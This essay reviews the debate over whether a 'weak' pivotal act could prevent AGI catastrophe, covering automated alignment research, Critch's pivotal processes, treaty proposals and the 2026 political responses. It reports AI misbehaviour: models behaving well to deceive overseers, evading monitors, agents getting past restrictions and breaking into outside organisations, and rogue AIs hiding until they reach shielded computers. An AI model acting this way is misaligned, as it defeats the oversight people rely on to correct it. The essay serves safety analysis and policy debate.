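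When Ngo asked what inventing nanotechnology would involve, Yudkowsky considered a similar case, a scientist that had ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He could not absolutely rule out that such a scientist could invent nanotechnology, but would find it very surprising. He thinks inventing nanotechnology requires throwing away old generalisations and finding new ways to state the questions. He also argued that developers could not train these skills directly, because real experiments are expensive and good enough simulations would be even more expensive. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to keep finding cleverer ways to use narrow systems.

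Yudkowsky's reply has some force for the GPU melters, because nobody has a list of tested parts for such machines and extra thinking does not make a laboratory experiment run faster. The reply has less force for an act that people already know how to perform but lack the time or staff for. Even for such an act, the objection to premise 5 does not show that the AI would be safe. Ten thousand fast copies of an AI with human-level abilities could do a lot of damage if they worked together against their operators.

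### Useful before it is dangerous

Premise 6 is a limited claim. Yudkowsky compares an AI that performs a pivotal act to a nuclear core that would melt down if its designers did not actively maintain certain properties. He allows that a well-aligned AI could be as safe as a well-run reactor, which harms nobody, and denies only that its operators could depend on its weakness.

Yudkowsky seems to expect that an AI able to perform a pivotal act will also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano sees many reasons why AIs might become superhuman at research before they get that good at manipulation: developers will train them mainly for research, give them tools for it and have many of them collaborate. By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, he expects them to be able to greatly speed up alignment work too. He grants that this does not solve the problem by itself, but thinks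 it would give people powerful help before the AIs were catastrophically dangerous.

This is a serious objection for an AI that assists with alignment research, but a weak one for the GPU melter. The team would be building whatever the AI designed, so the AI could kill people without having to manipulate anyone.

Much depends on how far skills spread beyond the tasks developers train. lc argues that the red-car argument turned out to be wrong in the way that matters, because AI companies spend billions of dollars on exercises for particular skills, and a model improves much faster at those than at everything else. A commenter replied that this is true at the margin within one generation of models, but that nearly all abilities rise together from one generation to the next. On this view, developers who want a much better alignment researcher have to build a model that is better at everything,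 including things they would prefer it to be bad at.

The evidence on alignment research itself is mixed. The same commenter said models were far better at programming than at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another reader of lc's essay replied that automated research had produced stronger published results on safety than on making AI more capable. Safety experiments tend to need less computing power, so an AI can try many more. The first commenter did not think these results dealt with the problems that matter most for a superintelligence. Figures on how much training in one skill improves others would help settle the dispute. lc was sure the companies had measured this, but nobody in the discussion had the numbers.

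People could also use a dangerous AI more safely if they could check its plans. Christiano says that in nearly every field it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it. One of lc's critics accepted that people might in principle be able to understand a design for GPU-burning nanomachines, but thought this could take months or years. They would have to check that the machines attacked only GPUs and left people and the AGI's off switch alone. A project with a four-month lead might not finish checking before other projects had AGI.

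Another way around premise 6 is to proceed in small steps. Christiano points out that developers train AIs continuously as their abilities grow, so no alignment method has to keep working across one enormous leap from a weak system to a strong one. lc makes the same point with OpenAI's models, arguing that methods that worked on GPT-3 do not have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as those for GPT-5.2 do, and so on for each later model.

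This works only while developers can tell whether each step has succeeded, and they could not do so once an AI behaved well to deceive them. One commenter on lc's essay thought Anthropic was approaching this point, because its checks relied substantially on its models being unable to hide misaligned behaviour. Christiano replies to Yudkowsky that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone may die, but if they succeed, they can then study the problems it would have concealed.

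The developers would also have to stop at the right level. The discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the difficulty of stopping at an AI that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. Plans to use such AIs as a defence against later ones depend on stopping there. The leading company would have to hold its AI at that level and use its lead of a few months to work on alignment, while its competitors kept making theirs stronger.

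## Whether a weaker act would be enough

Yudkowsky's 2022 list states that "there are no pivotal weak acts". Such an act would have to be something that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous, and that people could not do themselves today. It would also have to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He sees no reason why such an act should exist, since it takes a lot of power to keep everyone else from building AGI.

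One good example of a weaker act that would be enough would prove Yudkowsky wrong. The most serious candidates are an AI that speeds up alignment research, many modest measures by different institutions, and evidence of danger that persuades governments to act.

### An AI that speeds up alignment research

When Ngo suggested using the first AGI to make faster progress on alignment, Yudkowsky answered that this would take more dangerous kinds of thinking than designing nanomachines. Ngo argued that the AI would only be solving intellectual problems, not trying to achieve anything in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever people call the task. He thought the danger came from what the AI had to think about, because some problems can't be solved without coming very close to harmful plans.

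Ngo also doubted that an AI needs dangerous goals to be good at science. He thought people want power mainly because evolution rewarded similar behaviour, such as taking over the tribe. An AI trained to answer questions has no such history, so it might understand the world better than people do yet be much less inclined to act on it. Evolution has done very little to make human brains good at science, so Ngo expected an AI as good at science as Einstein to be much easier to build than one equally good at conquest. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he said that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can develop one without the other.

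Yudkowsky described a case in which a shallow AI might save the world. In it, aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Developers could train an AI to memorise an enormous number of simple proof patterns and search through combinations of them. It might find the proof without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work but didn't rule it out. He denied that "help us solve alignment" resembles this task. One difference is that a computer can check a proof, while nobody has an equivalent test for a solution to alignment.

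A LessWrong commenter defended Ngo's proposal by noting that human researchers cannot melt the world's GPUs, yet Yudkowsky agrees that they can do useful work on alignment. The commenter concluded that there should be a range of AI abilities, starting somewhat above the human level, that is enough to speed up alignment research but not to carry out a pivotal act. The commenter conceded that this range might be so narrow that AI passes through it very quickly.

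The commenter added that safety measures usually make an AI less capable. For example, an AI that acts only when it is very confident gets less done. An AI that could destroy the world without safety measures might therefore be too weak to protect it once its developers had added them, though it might still be a good researcher.

This makes a convincing case that an AI could do useful alignment research before it could carry out a pivotal act, but it doesn't show that such an AI could solve alignment. People have worked on alignment for more than twenty years without solving it, so we can't infer much about the ability needed to solve it from the ability needed to contribute.

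Another reader thought that even a narrow theorem prover might be worth the risk. Researchers tend to avoid approaches that depend on statements that look hard to prove, and they could explore many more ideas if a machine could settle such statements with little effort. This is a better use for Arbital's theorem-proving AI than searching for a single theorem that saves the world, but again it only helps people who still have to solve the problem.

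The worry about an AI researcher's goals would mostly disappear if the fast researchers were people, as in Arbital's example of fifty scientists whose brains an AI has scanned. The standard objection in LessWrong discussions is that a computer able to run human minds at high speed could also run AIs that surpass them, so dangerous AI would come first. One reader proposed that a limited AI could learn to scan small samples of living tissue, then work up through animals to people, but thought it would probably be too late by then. This act also would not be weak, because scanning a living brain in such detail seems to need nanotechnology about as advanced as the GPU melters.

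### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky could only guess when AI would do science. Yudkowsky considered whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 would write sound scientific papers and mostly expected that they would not. He thought that if people did get AI to write such papers within five years, it would probably be because the AI had learned something deep and was no longer shallow enough to be safe.

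Five years later, AI agents do carry out some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains language models to remove safety failures, with very little human help. The agent reduced political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic reported that its agents outperformed human researchers on "weak-to-strong" training, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. This problem is important because people would be the weaker supervisors of AGI. Anthropic presented such agents as a possible way for alignment research to keep up with the models.

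The broadest test came in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on fixing ten known failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. The best fixes also worked on tests the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

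On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, which Anthropic defines as the distance between a model's original score and a perfect one. Human researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents' method would raise its score to 94 and the human one to 68. Guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' results.

These results support Ngo and Christiano on an important point, since an AI that could not have taken over the world did better than experts at a real alignment task. But the title's "well-characterized" is a major restriction. People had already identified each failure and written a test to score it, so an agent could try a fix, check the score and try again. This is much more like looking for a proof of the ABC conjecture than aligning an AGI, which might fail in a way that nobody has a test for.

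It is also uncertain whether a fix that works on today's models would work on much stronger ones. One LessWrong reader saw no reason why alignment should generalise less well than competence, if people reward both while they still understand the AI's answers. Someone replied that almost any complicated long-term reward encourages competence, but very few reliably encourage alignment. The reader then agreed and concluded that an imperfect reward might produce good behaviour only while the AI was weaker than its teachers. A test on a model 4.7 times larger cannot show whether this is true, because that model is still weaker than its teachers in the relevant sense.

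*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a more general objection. It considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research from people and write the safety case (the argument and evidence that a system is safe) for each new generation of agents. It argues that this could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents tries to deceive them. Much of the work is hard to check, so it will contain errors that nobody notices. The agents will also tend to make the same errors, because they share training data and often the same network.

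Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw and each of ten reviewers has a 30% chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, it could be as high as 30%. Human researchers share biases too, but not to that extent. Large teams of agents may also be less aligned than single agents, since Anthropic found that teams produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned.

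Christiano expects checking research to be much easier than doing it. That seems right for a claim such as "this method raises the deception score from 60 to 94", which another laboratory can check by repeating the experiment. It is less convincing for the claim that no important test is missing, which is the kind of claim a team about to switch on an AGI would depend on.

Automated research is already central to the safety plans of DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, which doubts that companies will spend enough on it when the time comes. OpenAI's record justifies the doubt. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would build an automated alignment researcher, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to the plan itself,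 because a company that adopts it is admitting that alignment looks too hard for its own staff and is betting on an untried method.

Even complete success in alignment research would not stop other AGI projects. A reliable alignment method protects the world only if everybody who can build an AGI uses it, including those who are in a hurry or don't believe in the danger. Speeding up alignment research might be the most valuable thing a weak AI can do, but it would be pivotal only if something else made others adopt the results or wait for them.

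### Many contributions instead of one act

Christiano argues that this "something else" doesn't have to be a single act either. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he points out that hopes can be "disjunctive", meaning that there may be several ways to succeed and only one has to work. If five measures each had an independent 20% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 67%.

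Yudkowsky takes the opposite view. He told Ngo that removing five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two much harder ones remain. Every problem has to be solved, so the probabilities of solving them multiply. With five problems and a 20% chance of solving each, all five would be solved about once in 3,000 attempts.

Both calculations are correct, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which one describes the world. Alignment research fits Christiano's picture fairly well, because researchers can pursue many approaches and need only one that works. Stopping other projects fits Yudkowsky's better, because a single overlooked project could cause a disaster. Christiano replies that such a project would face a world full of capable, aligned AIs, which brings back the question of whether there is time to build those defences.

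In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course, and that no single AI could bring about a change this large through a weak, safe act. But he distinguishes the outcome from the way people reach it. He uses "pivotal act" for a change that one institution imposes on everyone, and "pivotal process" for a change that several states and companies each bring about in part.

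Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure, and a network of emitters could use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to burn out any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. One company might design the emitters, and different governments might install them on their own territory. Critch doesn't claim that this would succeed, but he thinks it would be safer than a pivotal act because the changes would come piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have to fear a laboratory that planned to change the whole world by itself.

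Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary these things are. Another reader concluded from the exchange that perhaps every practical route to such an outcome includes at least one step outside the Overton window, even if most steps look moderate.

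Another reader argued that security experts can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack, using code that nobody can modify, very few connections and three computers that check one another. A second reader replied that this works only for simple systems. A detector of rogue AI has to interpret large amounts of complicated data and receive frequent updates, so a sufficiently capable AI could probably hack it. The AI might also behave normally until it had moved to shielded computers. The first reader also worried about the emitters, which he or she compared to missiles. If the network mistakenly detected a rogue AI in Russia or China, somebody in another country might be about to fire a weapon at the supposed AI.

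These objections don't affect the general idea of a pivotal process, because Critch chose the immune system only as an illustration and asked readers to assume it would work. But whether it would work is the main question in the dispute about weak acts. The immune system would leave alone any project that looked well behaved until the project's AI escaped. It would also need to cover nearly the whole world. If states with 5% of the computing power had stayed out at the end of 2025, they would have had the equivalent of a million H100s, enough for almost seven training runs the size of Grok 4's.

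### Evidence that persuades governments

Critch had argued against pivotal acts two months earlier, in April 2022. He had heard dozens of people make the same argument for them. They said that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware, for instance with nanotechnology that targets GPUs.

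He accepted the first two statements, except that he would say "the world" lets the other projects continue, not "the group". This correction reflects his main objection, which is that the argument assumes the AGI team has to do everything itself. A company close to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and some of those people will help to bring in regulation. The company can contribute advice and technology without forcing anything on anyone.

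Critch also argued that planning a pivotal act does harm before anyone carries it out. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to cooperate with it. As the laboratory grows, its members will start to distrust newcomers who question the plan, and may suspect one another of wanting to abandon it. If they obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them.

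The plan would also frighten competitors. Staff change jobs and talk, so other companies would learn that a rival was prepared to break into their buildings or send machines to destroy their equipment. People there might fear for their lives if the attack went wrong. The companies would then have a strong reason to reach AGI first, and less patience for safety work. In his June essay, Critch added that the head of a laboratory with such a plan would have reason to be nervous too, because employees willing to violate other people's property for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against their employer.

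Critch complained that a habit of half-joking made this worse. At effective altruist and rationalist events, people would say that some laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he asked, many said that of course they didn't mean it, but he had also met at least a dozen people who did, and who thought it the only moral thing to do. Outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart, and he expected such talk to alarm people more as AI became more powerful.

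This criticism applies to Yudkowsky's example, although he says clearly that he isn't proposing it. His disclaimer is less helpful to someone who hears only the phrase "melt all GPUs" secondhand, and who may also know that he has an equally drastic plan that he won't describe.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable computers quickly in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a reckless state is building one. But he objected to AGI developers planning to hold this power themselves. A fire service is allowed to break down doors, but people would be alarmed if a private company trained its staff to break down doors at its competitors' offices.

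Yudkowsky replied that getting humanity to do this looked impossible in real life, and that he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch managed it. As an easier test, he suggested first getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. The comparison counts against Critch's view because there was still no ban in 2022, even though a pandemic had killed millions of people and far fewer companies made money from this research than from AI. In May 2025 the US government did suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, but this did not outlaw the research in other countries or in privately funded American laboratories.

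One commenter suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and somebody who ruled the world would need no superintelligence. Real plans lie in between. Using M again for the minimum power an AI needs, this means that M depends on the level of support, s:

M = M(s), where M falls as s rises

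With the full support of every major state, M could be zero, because governments can close data centers without help from AI. With no support, the team would need something like the GPU melters. Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak acts is most plausible when s is low. The commenter added that a shock such as COVID-19 can change politicians' priorities without making them wiser, and that people who have already prepared plans and contacts can then achieve much more.

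Christiano argues that an AI laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. An effective policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano still considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky considers survival. He concedes that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, and that COVID-19 lowered his confidence that humanity rises to such challenges.

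A LessWrong reader mentioned AI-generated propaganda as a pivotal act that might not anger governments. It might seem to offer political support without slow persuasion. Others objected that a media campaign in the United States would hardly stop a state-run project in China. A system that could change minds in every country would amount to a world government run through an AGI, which would be neither a weak act nor a safe one.

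### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

In their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed whether states could control AI as they control nuclear weapons. Ngo imagined someone in the 1930s predicting that within 30 years of the first bomb, anyone would be able to build one in their back yard, and governments would be too incompetent to prevent it. He couldn't have refuted the prediction then, but it turned out to be wrong. He expected people to find more ways to control AI as they learned how it worked. Limits on computing power, for example, had hardly seemed promising before large neural networks made computing power so important.

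Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear control had gone surprisingly well, but named several reasons for this that don't apply to AI. Uranium is not available everywhere, enrichment is difficult, and nobody profits from starting a nuclear war. Powerful AI, however, makes its owners richer the more powerful it gets. He compared it to a bomb that produces more gold the further people turn it up, until at some unmarked point it sets fire to the atmosphere. Better software also lets people do more with the same chips, whereas no new idea lets them build a bomb without the necessary material.

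Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements included inspections and worked. The biological weapons treaty had none, because the major powers didn't care enough, and the Soviet Union kept a large secret programme. Shulman thought the AI equivalent of that treaty would be a pleasant statement of safety principles that everyone signed while continuing to build AGI dangerously. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

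Yudkowsky granted that controlling hardware could gain time, but only for an imaginary AGI that resembled nuclear weapons, in that nobody would be tempted to turn up its power and everybody would know at what point it became deadly. He could believe that the great powers would keep such an AGI to themselves for seven years if governments held all the training chips and closed the public GPU farms. He did not expect real AGI to be like this. Ngo had just cited an OpenAI estimate that better software had reduced the computation needed for a given result 44-fold over seven years. Yudkowsky worried that a new method as important as deep learning might eventually force governments to control individual GPUs.

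### The limits proposed in 2025

The first political responses to AI risk looked much like Shulman's prediction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm. Neither document limited what AI systems anyone could build.

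Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large clusters in March 2023, and in early 2024 MIRI made an international halt its main goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They admitted that nobody knows the right number, and chose a low one to be safe.

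Later that year Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations. GPT-3's training run would have been legal, but the original GPT-4's was about 20 times the limit and Grok 4's about 500 times. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty by tracking chips, inspecting how people use them and banning research that could make the limits ineffective.

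An unmonitored cluster just under the treaty's threshold could do little harm with the methods of 2025. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations and nearly 2,500 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. But if software improved another 44-fold in seven years, those 16 chips could do as much as about 700 could with 2025 methods. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware.

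The proposed limits are surprisingly close to those in the GPU example, where Yudkowsky had the nanomachines destroy clusters of more than four GPUs. Unlike the nanomachines, the treaty would let existing data centers continue permitted work under supervision. It requires no AGI, so it isn't a weak act in Yudkowsky's sense, but something people could do now if enough of them agreed.

### The political events of 2026

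In 2022 Yudkowsky expected every sufficient act to stay outside the Overton window, and for most of the next four years he had little reason to change his mind. Competition was weakening even voluntary promises. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

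The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, changed the discussion. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. However, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Meta's chief executive implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

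Some employees went further than their employers. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 5 October, current and recently departed lab staff spoke about the risks at a New York City Council hearing. KSAT covered the hearing in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take up safety...*.

By 25 September, OpenAI had also paused training and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools, after agents had again got past their restrictions. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause was a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but it applied only to OpenAI and had no fixed length.

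The US government rejected a slowdown. President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. In late September he promised never to "stifle" the technology, but on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

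Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on the subject, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

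| Measure | Who has to comply | Would it stop every project? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | No. Its competitors can continue |
| Amodei's proposals | Companies and states that agree | No. They would slow those that take part |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No. It sets no limit on training and covers no Chinese developer |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments, which have agreed to talk | No, though a treaty would need such talks |
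| Critch's AI immune system | States that install the emitters | No. It would act only against AIs that appear to be rogue |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Every state with significant computing power | Yes, if inspections work and the ban on research holds |

Critch was right that alarming evidence can persuade more people to support restraint. In April 2022 it would have been hard to imagine the heads of the two leading laboratories publicly agreeing that the industry should control its pace. As he had predicted, the evidence also came from AIs far too weak to design a GPU melter. But in response to it, the companies moved much further toward restraint than the US government, which adopted the least demanding measures.

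Yudkowsky's expectation has therefore held up so far for acts that would stop every project, but not for the milder steps that might lead to such an act. The Overton window can move again, but if moving it far enough for a treaty took a worse accident, that accident would have to convince the US and Chinese governments and still leave people able to respond. Christiano thinks such accidents are likely to happen before one that leaves people unable to respond, while Yudkowsky doubts that governments would respond well even after such an accident.
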